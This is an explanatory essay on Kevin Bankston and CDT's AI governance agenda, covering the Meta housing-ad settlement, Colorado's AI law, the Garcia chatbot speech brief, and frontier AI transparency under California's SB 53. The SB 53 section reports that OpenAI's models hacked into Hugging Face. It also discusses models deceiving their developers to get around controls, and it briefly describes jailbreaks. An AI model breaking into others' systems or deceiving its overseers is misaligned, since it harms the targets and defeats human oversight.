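# Kevin Bankston's AI governance agenda at the Center for Democracy and Technology

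## Who is Kevin Bankston, and what does he do at CDT?

Kevin Bankston is an American lawyer who has worked on internet speech, government surveillance and, more recently, artificial intelligence. He is Senior Advisor on AI Governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in technology. He returned there in 2023 after four years at Meta. He also teaches a course on generative AI, free speech and copyright at Georgetown Law, which still listed him in the CDT post in May 2026.

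Nearly all of Bankston's work before Meta concerned civil liberties, the freedoms that limit what government may do to people, such as free speech and privacy. But much of what his unit at CDT now does concerns civil rights, which protect people against discrimination by companies as well as by government. For example, the unit works out how to measure bias in automated decisions.

### Speech, surveillance and coalitions

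Bankston started at the American Civil Liberties Union in New York on 10 September 2001, as a fellow litigating internet free-speech cases. He had planned to focus on online speech and copyright. In CDT's May 2024 newsletter, he recalled that the terrorist attacks the next day and the USA PATRIOT Act that followed led him to spend a decade on internet privacy and surveillance instead.

He did most of that work during nearly ten years at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. *After Meta, Bankston furthers 'responsible AI development' with CDT*, Bryant's profile for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes him as a lead counsel in the lawsuits against the National Security Agency (NSA) and AT&T over the agency's warrantless wiretapping. In those years he often fought technology companies, including what is now Meta, over consumer privacy, but frequently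 sided with them on government surveillance and online speech. He called himself "an angry but reasonable advocate" who would criticise a company but also listen to it about what was technically possible.

The overlap in interests made possible a campaign that Bankston still counts among his proudest moments. He first joined CDT in 2012 as director of its Free Expression Project, and around 2013 he helped bring companies and civil-society groups together to demand more openness about government surveillance orders to internet and phone companies. Companies whose customers suspected them of handing over data wholesale had reason to want figures on those orders made public, and advocates needed the figures to argue about whether the surveillance went too far. In November 2013 Bankston testified before a Senate subcommittee on a surveillance transparency bill, and Congress later passed new transparency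 requirements.

He credits the coalition with leading Congress to act. It probably helped, though Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA had begun that June and would have pushed legislators somewhat in the same direction anyway.

Bankston describes building "big-tent coalitions" as a CDT speciality, and in 2024 he built another, of civil-society groups and academics, to argue against new restrictions on openly publishing large AI models. Working through coalitions limits what he can ask for, because every member has to agree to it. In 2013, an alliance ranging from privacy litigators to telecoms and internet firms could agree to demand disclosure of the surveillance orders, but not an end to the surveillance.

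Between his two periods at CDT, Bankston directed the Open Technology Institute at New America, a Washington think tank. He was already working on AI policy there. New America's *Arizona State University and OTI Launch "AI Policy Futures"* names him as co-director of a project that searched science fiction for ideas about governing AI.

### Four years at Meta

In 2019 Facebook (now Meta) asked Bankston, a past critic of the company, to help it develop AI responsibly. He became its first AI policy director, founded its AI policy team, and was one of the founding leaders of its Responsible AI organisation, which advised the other product teams on their AI systems. He told Bryant he was drawn to the job partly because the company was a leader in developing AI but not yet in showing that it did so responsibly. He also trusted his future boss, Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer,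 to back him in unpopular internal arguments and never to make him publicly defend something he did not believe.

Much of the job was procedural. His team wrote principles, which it called pillars, for decisions about AI products. It also clarified how the company reviewed those products and told product teams where to take hard questions. One of the hardest was how to detect bias in ad delivery without knowing users' demographic traits, a problem Meta had to solve after the US housing department took it to court.

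Bankston says this experience mainly gave him a sense of what is feasible. When companies tell regulators and advocates that a safeguard is out of reach, someone who has worked on both sides can "call B.S." if that is untrue, he told Bryant, and can also confirm it if the company has a real practical point. An advocate who treats every such claim as an excuse will sooner or later campaign for a rule that nobody can follow, and regulators will have less reason to listen the next time.

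Bankston told IAPP that he also learned at Meta how outsiders can best support the ethics advocates inside a company who are trying to change their leaders' minds. Those advocates can presumably do more with a precise, workable demand from outside than with a general denunciation. (The IAPP article is undated, but it describes the Lab's launch as recent and the EU's AI Act as still a proposal, so it dates from late 2023 or early 2024. Bryant's profile, also undated, came out after the launch.)

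This inside knowledge is of limited use to others. Bankston cannot share what he learned in confidence. When Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, asked him on the podcast The Road to Accountable AI in October 2024 why Meta publishes its most powerful models, he kept to public facts and added that he had been on parental leave for much of the decision-making. His direct knowledge of a large developer also ends in 2023, which is a long time ago in AI.

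In the interview, Bankston showed some willingness to criticize Meta, where he had been an executive. He objected to a clause in the licence for its Llama models that shuts out companies with more than 700 million monthly users unless they negotiate separate terms, and said that Meta should either remove it or stop calling Llama open source. He did not present his departure as a protest, and said he left because the job was stressful and time-consuming, his wife had just had a baby, and he wanted to apply what he had learned at Meta to civil society work.

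### The AI Governance Lab

CDT announced its AI Governance Lab on 23 October 2023, a week before President Biden signed an executive order on AI. In its newsletter that week, *AI Regulation Heats Up* (2023), CDT promised that the Lab would engage directly with AI companies, support public-interest advocates and guide policymakers on standards and best practices. Biometric Update's *New public policy group forms to address AI risks* lists three philanthropies among the funders: the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment.

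Miranda Bogen is the Lab's founding director. She previously worked on Bankston's team at Meta, where she led efforts to measure and reduce race and gender bias in ad delivery. Accounts of Bankston's role differ slightly. Bryant describes him as leading the Lab with Bogen, and Bankston told Werbach that they founded it together. But he also told Werbach that she is the director and he is a senior advisor, both to the Lab and to CDT's leadership on other AI questions. CDT uses the same titles.

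By mid-2024 the leadership team also included a research fellow, Gabriel Nicholas, and a senior technologist, Hannah Quay-de la Vallee. According to CDT, four outside experts advised the team: Deb Raji of the Mozilla Foundation, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, and Dave Willner of Stanford. They served in a personal capacity.

Bankston told Bryant that the Lab concentrates less on influencing policymakers directly than on supplying expertise, standards and best practices that can later support policy proposals. This is unusual for a unit inside an advocacy organisation. His reason is that nobody, including his own side, yet knows well enough which ways of detecting and reducing AI risks are practical, which is also why he is wary of broad rules. Bogen told IAPP that most people can agree on high-level principles, but implementation determines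 whether a measure holds AI developers accountable. She also wanted to correct the tendency to look for AI expertise only in the industry that builds the systems.

Bankston thinks the field is short of experts as well as knowledge. It has too few people to develop good practices, apply them consistently, or check whether companies are applying them.

The Lab's first major report, *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, is a good example of the approach. CDT published the 120-page report in May 2024 to help companies, government agencies and researchers look for discrimination in AI systems, particularly when they have no demographic data about the people affected. To find out whether a hiring tool rejects more Black applicants than white ones, someone has to know or estimate who is Black, and both collecting that information and guessing it can raise privacy problems.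 Companies would still face this problem under a law that simply ordered them to test for bias. The report examines the implications of the different ways to collect or estimate the data.

A guide from the same spring recommends a sociotechnical approach, which means judging an AI system together with the people and institutions that build and use it, not by technical tests alone. The Lab's subjects have since changed with the technology. CDT's August 2025 summary of its AI work mentions AI agents, personalised AI, and a report with the Ada Lovelace Institute on AI assurance, the young field that tries to make sure AI works as its makers intend. CDT's *January U.S. Newsletter* (2026) announced a paper on the race for revenue among advanced AI companies.

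The Lab can influence rules by supplying methods, and it also takes part in processes where officials write them. CDT (2024) reported that by November 2024 the Lab was engaging with the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also belonged to the consortium around the US government's AI Safety Institute and was active in MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, two groups in which companies and outsiders work on shared practices. If a regulator later requires a test that the Lab helped to design, the Lab will have shaped that regulation without lobbying for it. In practice, this work differs from lobbying in its timing. Bankston told Werbach that the aim is a technically informed basis for "eventual legislation and regulation".

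Several terms recur in the debates the Lab joins. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which companies build many products, and frontier models are the most capable of these. Algorithmic harm is harm that an automated system causes in use, such as when a biased hiring tool screens out good candidates or a benefits system wrongly denies a claim. Catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass casualties or escapes human control, with human extinction ("existential risk") as the extreme case. Bankston wants regulators to attend to both algorithmic harm and catastrophic risk. Pre-deployment assessment means testing a model's abilities and risks before its release. Transparency-washing is token disclosure that places little burden on a company and does not make it accountable.

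### Whose view is it?

Bankston advises the Lab but does not run it, so CDT's positions on AI are not necessarily his. The AI views he has voiced in his own name come mostly from a few interviews: the two IAPP articles, a short Q&A in CDT's May 2024 newsletter, and the podcast with Werbach, which is the fullest at just under forty minutes. On the podcast, he asked listeners to attribute anything he said about the First Amendment to "Kevin the scholar", since it was not necessarily CDT's position, but when he summarised what "we" had argued to the government, he meant CDT.

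CDT's comments to government agencies and the Lab's reports represent the organisation's position. They make up most of the record by volume and contain nearly all of the detail. They include CDT's (2025) comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and the 120-page report on demographic measurement.

Bankston's role in writing such a document is sometimes known. In March 2024 CDT answered a request for comment on open foundation models from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department. The CDT notice of that filing (2024) presents it as CDT's perspective and names no author, but the show notes to The Road to Accountable AI's *Kevin Bankston* (2024) list the comments as his work. He probably agrees with the gist, which he defended at length on the podcast. The filing still commits CDT as an organisation, but where Bankston's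 authorship is known, it is worth stating alongside CDT's name.

Joint letters need more caution, because they record only what all the signers could accept. *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), a letter to the Commerce Secretary that the Open Source Initiative signed and published, lists Bankston as one of its two contacts. Twenty-three organisations and 24 academics signed it, including the EFF, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the R Street Institute, which rarely want the same things from government. The signers wrote that they approached the subject from "a wide range of perspectives", and many of the organisations were submitting more detailed comments of their own. A sentence in the letter is good evidence of something CDT was willing to support, but weak evidence of what CDT or Bankston would choose if writing alone. One can infer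 almost nothing from what the letter leaves out.

There is even less evidence linking Bankston to the text of other coalition letters. CDT joined more than 85 groups in a letter to Congress in October 2023, and in 2025 it joined more than 140 in a letter to Senate leaders opposing a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. CDT's newsletters describe both letters but don't mention Bankston in connection with either.

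## What kind of AI regulation does he want, and how do rights shape it?

Bankston told Bryant that he was eager for "meaningful, sensible AI regulation as soon as possible", but that very broad or vague attempts at it would probably waste a lot of people's time and effort.

The reasoning is roughly that a rule ordering companies to reduce the risks of AI helps only if somebody knows how to detect and reduce those risks, and for many of them nobody does yet. Legislators who write the rule anyway cannot tell whether they are asking for something routine or impossible, and a company can comply formally by doing whatever it finds convenient. Bankston would therefore ask how to regulate AI in a particular context, or how to regulate a type of model deployed in a particular way, rather than whether to regulate AI. For each case he wants to know which risk people worry about and why, what data and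 technology could reduce it, and what would induce companies to build and use the remedy.

Different AI harms need different tests and rules. A rule can require a comparison of a hiring tool's rejection rates for women and men if the concern is that it rejects qualified women. Concerns that a chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves require a different test, and any rule about what the chatbot may say must comply with the First Amendment. A general duty to make AI safe would cover both cases without specifying what to do in either.

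Bankston did not think the European Union's progress on its AI Act, then a proposal and since adopted, should hurry the United States. "I don't think it's a race," he told IAPP. He said the EU's speed might mean that the US should follow the same path, or that it should explore another one and avoid duplicating the work. These remarks don't show whether he would want an American version of the Act.

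### The Meta advertising case

Bankston used a case from his time at Meta to show how hard the details can be. A landlord might advertise an apartment to every adult in a city. Meta's algorithms then choose which of those people see the ad, and their predictions about who will be interested can skew the audience towards one sex or race, even though the landlord didn't ask for this.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) investigated Meta, charged it with discrimination and referred the matter to the Justice Department, which sued in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act. According to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the case settled six days later. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which was the most the Act then allowed but trivial for a company of its size. More importantly, it agreed to build a system to make the audience that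 sees a housing ad more closely match the one the advertiser selected.

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng et al., 2023) describes how the system works. A team at Meta wrote it, including Bogen, who now directs the Lab. For each group, the system compares two shares of ad impressions, where an impression is one showing of an ad to one user. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the impressions, from any advertiser, that the selected audience received in the previous thirty days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of this particular ad. Meta calls the gap between the two distributions the variance and calculates it as half the sum of the absolute differences across the groups. This equals the smallest fraction of impressions that would have to move between groups for the distributions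 to match.

In an invented example, women account for 55% of the eligible impressions for an apartment ad and men for 45%. The ad runs 1,000 times, 430 to women and 570 to men. The variance is ½ × (|0.55 − 0.43| + |0.45 − 0.57|) = 0.12, or 12%. To match the eligible audience, 120 impressions would have to move from men to women. Moving 20 would be enough to meet a 10% limit.

Bryant's profile is only partly right to describe the problem as detecting bias without users' demographic data. Meta can use the gender that users state, as Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, but it has to estimate race. It does this by combining a person's surname and zip code with census statistics to calculate the probability that the person belongs to each racial group. The estimate will often be wrong about an individual,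 but it can still be useful for the total over thousands of impressions, provided that the errors are not all in the same direction. Meta processes the estimates in batches and adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can trace them to one user. The noise makes the measurement less accurate, especially for ads with few impressions.

Meta then has to change who sees the ad, which it does in the auction for each ad slot. Software trained on past results receives a statistical summary of the user and the direction of the ad's current imbalance. If it predicts that showing the ad to this user would reduce the imbalance, it raises the bid. Otherwise it leaves the bid alone or, in a later version, lowers it. The summary leaves out sex and race but must still contain information correlated with both, or the software could do no better than chance. In a two-week live test, the version that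 could also lower bids cut the share of housing ads outside the 10% limit by 76% for gender and 54% for estimated race.

In January 2023 the Justice Department announced the targets. By the end of that year, 91.7% of housing ads had to be within 10% for sex, and 81.0% had to be within 10% for estimated race. These figures apply to ads with at least 1,000 impressions, according to Imana and colleagues. The agreement kept Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026.

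Meeting such targets does not necessarily help anyone find a home. Imana and colleagues note that the settlement counts impressions, not people. In the illustration above, Meta could comply by replacing 20 showings to men with second showings to 20 women who had already seen the ad, and no additional woman would learn of the apartment. The settlement also counts every ad equally regardless of size, so Meta could apply the system mainly to small advertisers. When the researchers ran the same ads with and without the system, it reduced the variance but raised the advertiser's cost per person reached. An alternative they tried, which splits an ad's budget, reached more people in every group and cost less than Meta's system.

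Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, could not easily have noticed any of this, because it recalculated the results from aggregate data that Meta supplied and received no information about costs.

The case supports Bankston's view that a rule's details determine whether it does any good. An order simply to stop discriminating would have left open what to count, what baseline to compare it against, and how to learn anyone's race. The parties answered those questions, down to a decimal place, but chose a measure that Meta could satisfy without widening anyone's access to housing. Specific rules can also fail, so someone outside the company has to be able to check them.

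The Lab's 2024 report on demographic measurement addresses the same problem for organisations without Meta's resources. CDT presents it as a response to governments that increasingly expect developers and users of AI to look for bias on their own initiative. CDT's summary recommends no single method, which is probably right, because the privacy risks differ by method. A company that asks people their race creates a sensitive record that it can leak or misuse. Estimating race from names and addresses avoids asking but classifies people without their knowledge. Adding noise, as Meta does, protects people's privacy but, as Imana and colleagues observe, makes the results harder for outsiders to verify.

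### Civil rights and Colorado's AI law

CDT wants binding rules now mainly to protect civil rights. A biased system that screens job applicants or borrowers can turn away thousands of people, most of whom will never learn that it exists. In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on such systems, Senate Bill 205. It covered "consequential decisions" such as those about jobs, loans and housing. It required companies to assess high-risk tools for discrimination and to tell people when AI played a part in a decision about them, and it allowed people to appeal to a human.

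Matt Scherer, CDT's senior policy counsel, was its spokesman on the bill, not Bankston. In a joint statement with Consumer Reports, Scherer called it "much-needed baseline legislation". But he told The Colorado Sun (2024) that enforcement was weak, the small-business exemption was far too wide, and companies could abuse the trade-secret exemption. He still thought the bill was as good as he could have hoped for.

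That December, CDT and twelve other groups signed a letter asking Colorado to keep the law and strengthen it (Consumer Federation of America, 2024). They wanted consumers to be able to sue, and they wanted the law to ban the sale or use of discriminatory decision systems outright instead of only requiring reasonable care. Under a duty of care, a company whose tool discriminates can defend itself by showing that it was careful, a defence that ordinary discrimination law often doesn't allow.

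The letter also praised the law's "broad definition of covered systems", which sounds like the opposite of what Bankston recommends. The coalition's slides, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, support this breadth by citing a New York City ordinance on hiring software that covered only tools that dominate or replace human judgement. An employer could decide that its software was just one factor among many and disclose nothing. Outsiders could not dispute that decision because they did not know the employer used the software. According to the slides, a detailed study found that companies had almost totally ignored the ordinance.

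The two positions are compatible if a law can be broad without being vague. SB 205 named the decisions it covered and the duties attached to them, which largely answers Bankston's question about how to regulate AI in a given context. It was broad only in which software it covered. The Colorado Technology Association, however, complained to the governor that many of the requirements were "vague and very broad" and that nobody understood how they would work in practice.

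The law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. In April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing among other things that it was unconstitutionally vague and compelled speech, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that a court order of 27 April put the law on hold. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement.

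The replacement drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk management programmes, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) explains. It leaves mostly notice and a chance to object. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the act, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), companies must tell people when they are dealing with a covered system and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, describe the part the system played. People can then correct wrong data and ask for human review. The act gives consumers no new right to sue, and until 2030 the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed before taking it to court.

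These duties begin on 1 January 2027, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) confirmed on 20 November in *A view from DC*. Business groups are still contesting the details. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve more months and a narrower test of when software materially influences a decision. As in New York, that test determines which companies have to disclose anything.

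### Free speech and the Garcia brief

CDT wants AI regulated to protect civil rights, but it holds that civil liberties limit the form the rules can take. Its clearest statement of that limit is the *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), filed with EFF that June in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who used them heavily. In May, the judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. CDT and EFF asked the judge to let an appeals court consider the speech question immediately, but took no side on who should win the case.

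CDT and EFF argue that a chatbot's words reflect the expression of the people who help produce them. Developers choose the training text, tell human raters which answers to prefer, and write standing instructions about what to emphasise or avoid. A company could, for example, have its raters reward answers that criticise abortion. Users add their own expression when they ask for a poem or a sermon. They concede that nobody controls the exact output, but CDT and EFF compare developers to cable companies, whose choice of channels the Supreme Court has treated as protected although they do not write the programmes.

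They also argue that people have a right to receive information, whether or not its source has any right to send it. They cite *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda. They warn that without such protection, a state could forbid chatbots from writing wedding vows for same-sex couples.

Matthew Bergman, one of the lawyers for the families suing chatbot companies, denies that anyone is speaking when a chatbot responds. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), he called the technology "purely a process of statistical correlation" that runs on its own once a developer has set some rough parameters. This is a fair objection to the argument that chatbot output expresses developers' choices, since those choices explain a chatbot's general slant much better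 than they explain an individual message. The objection is weaker against the argument that users have a right to receive information, because that argument doesn't require a speaker.

Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, objected that speech can still be incitement, a threat or sexual exploitation, none of which the law protects. That objection is harder to answer on the brief's own terms.

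CDT and EFF could reply that they argued only a threshold point, that chatbot output is protected. They wrote that this protection would not settle how strictly courts should review a regulation and would not rule out liability. In its summary of the brief, EFF adds that governments can regulate chatbots if they tailor the rules to the harm.

In practice, the dispute is therefore about which rules are narrow enough. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, argues that chatbots deserve much weaker protection than social media, and would require user accounts, age checks and parental controls. But even Thayer advises legislators to avoid rules that single out particular content. A tailored rule has to specify the harm it addresses, so on this point constitutional law gives legislators a reason to do what Bankston recommends on practical grounds.

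The brief was signed by Kit Walsh of EFF, not Bankston, and also lists Corynne McSherry of EFF. Becca Branum of CDT's Free Expression Project spoke publicly for CDT on the issue. Bankston teaches the subject at Georgetown Law, but that doesn't establish what he thinks of this case.

The judge declined to send the question to the appeals court. The case later settled without a definitive answer, according to *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026). Lyons thinks many chatbot outputs are protected.

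### Does insisting on specifics delay protection?

An obvious objection to Bankston's approach is that people are being harmed while experts work out the details, and that companies can always say the methods are not ready. His answer, as far as he has given one, is the Lab, which tries to supply the methods sooner.

Specific rules can become law quickly. In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, California's governor signed a law that requires chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to limit the sexual material that minors see. Colorado's much broader law, passed in 2024, never came into force. The comparison is imperfect because child safety is an unusually popular cause, but a narrow rule also gives fewer industries a reason to oppose it.

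The Meta case supports the objectors. HUD acted before there was an agreed way to measure bias in ad delivery, relying on the Fair Housing Act, a general ban on discrimination that is decades older than the technology. The threat of liability made Meta work out how to measure the bias. Bankston's warning is strongest against laws that prescribe a process for managing every kind of AI risk, because legislators need to know which processes work. It is weaker against a law that forbids a result and leaves the company to find out how to avoid it. CDT itself asked Colorado for such a ban in December 2024, seven months after the Lab published its report on the difficulty of measuring discrimination.

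## How would CDT make AI developers transparent and accountable?

Legislators who do not yet know which safeguards work can start by requiring companies to disclose what they know. CDT set out this approach most fully in its April 2025 comments on a California policy working group's draft report about frontier AI. The comments state CDT's position and name Miranda Bogen, not Bankston, as the contact. They are consistent with Bankston's remark to Bryant that little is known about which safeguards are practical, but that is not enough to attribute them to him.

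### Evidence-seeking policy

CDT agreed with the working group that rules should be grounded in evidence, and praised it for not treating a lack of evidence as a reason to wait. Companies keep much of the information to themselves and researchers still understand the models poorly, so CDT expects the evidence to arrive too slowly unless governments act. It therefore favours "evidence-seeking policy", meaning rules that compel the release of information needed to write later rules. For example, a legislature may not know how much help with cyberattacks is too much for a public model to give. It can still require developers to publish how they test for this, and set a limit once it has a few years of results to compare.

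Companies already publish some of this information voluntarily, but CDT considers that an unstable basis for policy. Developers test for the same danger in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare, and they can stop publishing at any time. CDT cites press reports that Google had broken a 2023 promise to publish a report with every significant new model. It also expects the temptation to withhold reports to grow as models become more capable, because delaying a release for testing and paperwork will cost more in lost revenue and the tests will be more likely to find something the company would rather not publish.

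CDT supported its case with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score developers on 100 points of disclosure. The averages CDT quoted rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports a lower average, 40.69, for 13 companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Only 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

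The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the change, because the researchers made the index stricter and kept only nine of the 100 indicators the same. Much of the earlier rise also came from letting companies submit information they had not previously published. Reversals by individual companies are better evidence for CDT. Wan and colleagues note that AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, when it was still one of the three most open companies.

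### What CDT asked California for

CDT's first request was that developers disclose both their technical safeguards and how they govern themselves. It wanted them to explain how they judge whether a safeguard works, how they decide that a model is safe enough to release, and what they will do if a serious risk materialises. This request follows from the Lab's sociotechnical approach. CDT's example is defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Researchers compete to build defences that score well on benchmarks, but outsiders cannot tell whether a score is adequate without knowing how the developer makes decisions about jailbreaks.

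CDT also wanted developers to publish their pre-deployment assessments in enough detail for independent experts to criticise and replicate them. It objected to summaries that rate a model's overall risk as "low" or "medium".

Suppose a developer announces that its new model poses a "medium" risk of helping people break into computer networks. A regulator can do little with this except ask for more information. Now suppose the developer also publishes its method (the numbers here are invented). It gave the model 50 break-in tasks, with an hour for each, and the model completed nine, or 18%. The company counts anything above 25% as high risk. The regulator can now see that the test is too small to show whether the risk is medium or high, because even if the 50 tasks are a fair sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 10% to 31%. The regulator can also have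 an independent laboratory repeat the test with five hours per task, which is closer to the time a patient criminal would spend. If the model then completes 16 tasks, or 32%, it is high risk by the company's own definition. The laboratory could also give the same tasks to a rival's model.

CDT cites OpenAI's o3-mini as a real example of such a shift. The model's score on a hard mathematics benchmark was substantially different when the research group Epoch AI ran the test itself.

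Replication after release may come too late, so CDT asked the working group to consider how to give qualified outsiders access before release "where warranted". The draft already proposed legal protection for independent researchers but left out pre-release testing by outsiders. CDT asked for incentives, a weaker measure than a mandate, and named the US and UK government institutes and the nonprofit METR as example testers. Their access still depends largely on the developer's goodwill. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, while promising "wide-ranging access" to a different outside body. A developer that can choose its testers can presumably avoid any it expects to be harsh.

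CDT suggested that developers update their reports at regular intervals, in addition to reporting on each major release. Developers usually publish a system card, a document describing a model and its tests, when they release a major new model. The frequent small updates they make between those releases may not each deserve a card, but together they can change a model's abilities and risks considerably.

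Finally, CDT endorsed the draft's plan for adverse event reporting, in which someone notifies the authorities when an AI system causes harm. These reports are useful because tests before release cannot cover everything people will do with a model. For the same reason, CDT wants researchers to get data on how people use these systems. It thinks companies can share this data without exposing individual users.

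### Transparency-washing and compelled speech

CDT insists on detail because it thinks a vague mandate can do more harm than good. It warns of transparency-washing, or token disclosure. Legislators have limited political will to act on AI, and regulators have limited staff, so an empty disclosure rule can use up the opportunity for a good one. CDT therefore wants each requirement to come with a stated purpose and with incentives for companies to report honestly.

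Transparency rules also have to be written with the Constitution in mind, because an order to publish something can count as compelled speech. Courts generally review compelled speech very strictly, although they are more lenient about some kinds of disclosure. CDT cites *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court held that X would probably succeed in challenging part of a California law that made large social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court saw the requirement as forcing companies to take public positions on contested questions.

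By that reasoning, a law that makes a developer publish the tasks and scores from a hacking test is fairly likely to hold up in court, since these are facts. A law that makes the developer explain why it finds the remaining risk acceptable is more likely to be struck down, but CDT wants that explanation too. CDT advised writing mandates that produce useful information and survive in court, which in practice means writing them narrowly.

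### How much of this is in SB 53?

California's governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier AI law, on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenues above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law's findings, which resemble CDT's argument, state that leading developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them report consistently or sufficiently. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes this approach, a form of evidence-seeking policy, as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence for future regulation.

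CDT does not appear to have published an assessment of the finished law, so the comparison below sets its April 2025 requests against the text of the statute. (In an analysis for the California Legislature, "CDT" refers to the state's Department of Technology. The Center for Digital Democracy, which signed Encode AI (2025)'s letter urging the governor to approve the bill, is also a separate group.)

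| CDT's request | What SB 53 requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of internal governance | A published framework covering governance practices, decisions to deploy and responses to critical incidents | Risks short of catastrophe |
| Assessments that outsiders can replicate | Summaries of the assessments and their results, with redactions for trade secrets and security | Enough detail to repeat a test |
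| Independent testing before release | A statement of how far third-party evaluators took part | Any duty to give them access |
| Reports at regular intervals | A yearly review of the framework, and a report with each new or "substantially modified" model | Regular public reports on models between releases |
| Reporting of harmful incidents | A report to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Most incidents in which nobody is hurt |

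CDT got the most of what it wanted on governance and the least on replication. According to the legislative analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, so a developer could probably comply with a "medium" rating and a few paragraphs about the test. Independent testing might have gone further. The July 2025 version would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have required audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, according to Lawfare.

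The law leaves developers partly responsible for handling the problem CDT described with small updates, because each company's framework sets out how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, but these summaries are confidential.

The incident-reporting rule is narrow. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. If such a break-in caused no injuries or enormous damage, the statute would require a report only if the model had also deceived its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and had materially increased catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from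 a single incident of certain kinds. The law would not cover a hiring tool that rejected thousands of qualified women at all. The public cannot request individual incident reports, though the state must publish anonymised annual reports from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

Congress can block state laws like this one. In 2025 CDT opposed the proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI legislation, arguing that states should remain "laboratories of democracy" while Congress fails to act. A moratorium that broad would probably have stopped SB 53. Opposing it was natural for an organisation that wants evidence soon, though companies could fairly complain if fifty states each demanded a different report.

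### The unpublished federal framework

In 2026 CDT also demanded transparency from the federal government. An executive order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to create a voluntary framework under which developers would submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft went to Washington on 4 August to go over the draft. The White House had no plans to publish it, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

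The order says the framework is not a licensing requirement. But Forlini reports that in June the government had effectively taken two Anthropic models off the market through export controls, and made them available again after working with the company on security. After that, developers may feel they have to go through the review.

Twenty-eight organisations wrote to President Trump on 9 September asking for the framework's release. According to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, CDT and Americans for Responsible Innovation led the letter. In it, the organisations accept that the government may need to withhold some parts for national security or confidentiality, but they insist on the release of the standards, requirements, structure and operational details (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They also argue that rules known only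 to the largest companies put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to see the framework before it writes its own guardrails.

The letter, which is the coalition's rather than Bankston's, resembles the campaign over surveillance orders that he helped build in 2013. Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen would disagree about how strictly the government should control AI models, but both can object to secret controls.

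Others were pressing for the same information. In August, a letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) asked the administration to explain its process and standards for restricting models in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. That would be a practical way to protect real secrets without hiding the rules. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to enforce a records request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government responded with 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI …* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the questions outsiders could not answer.

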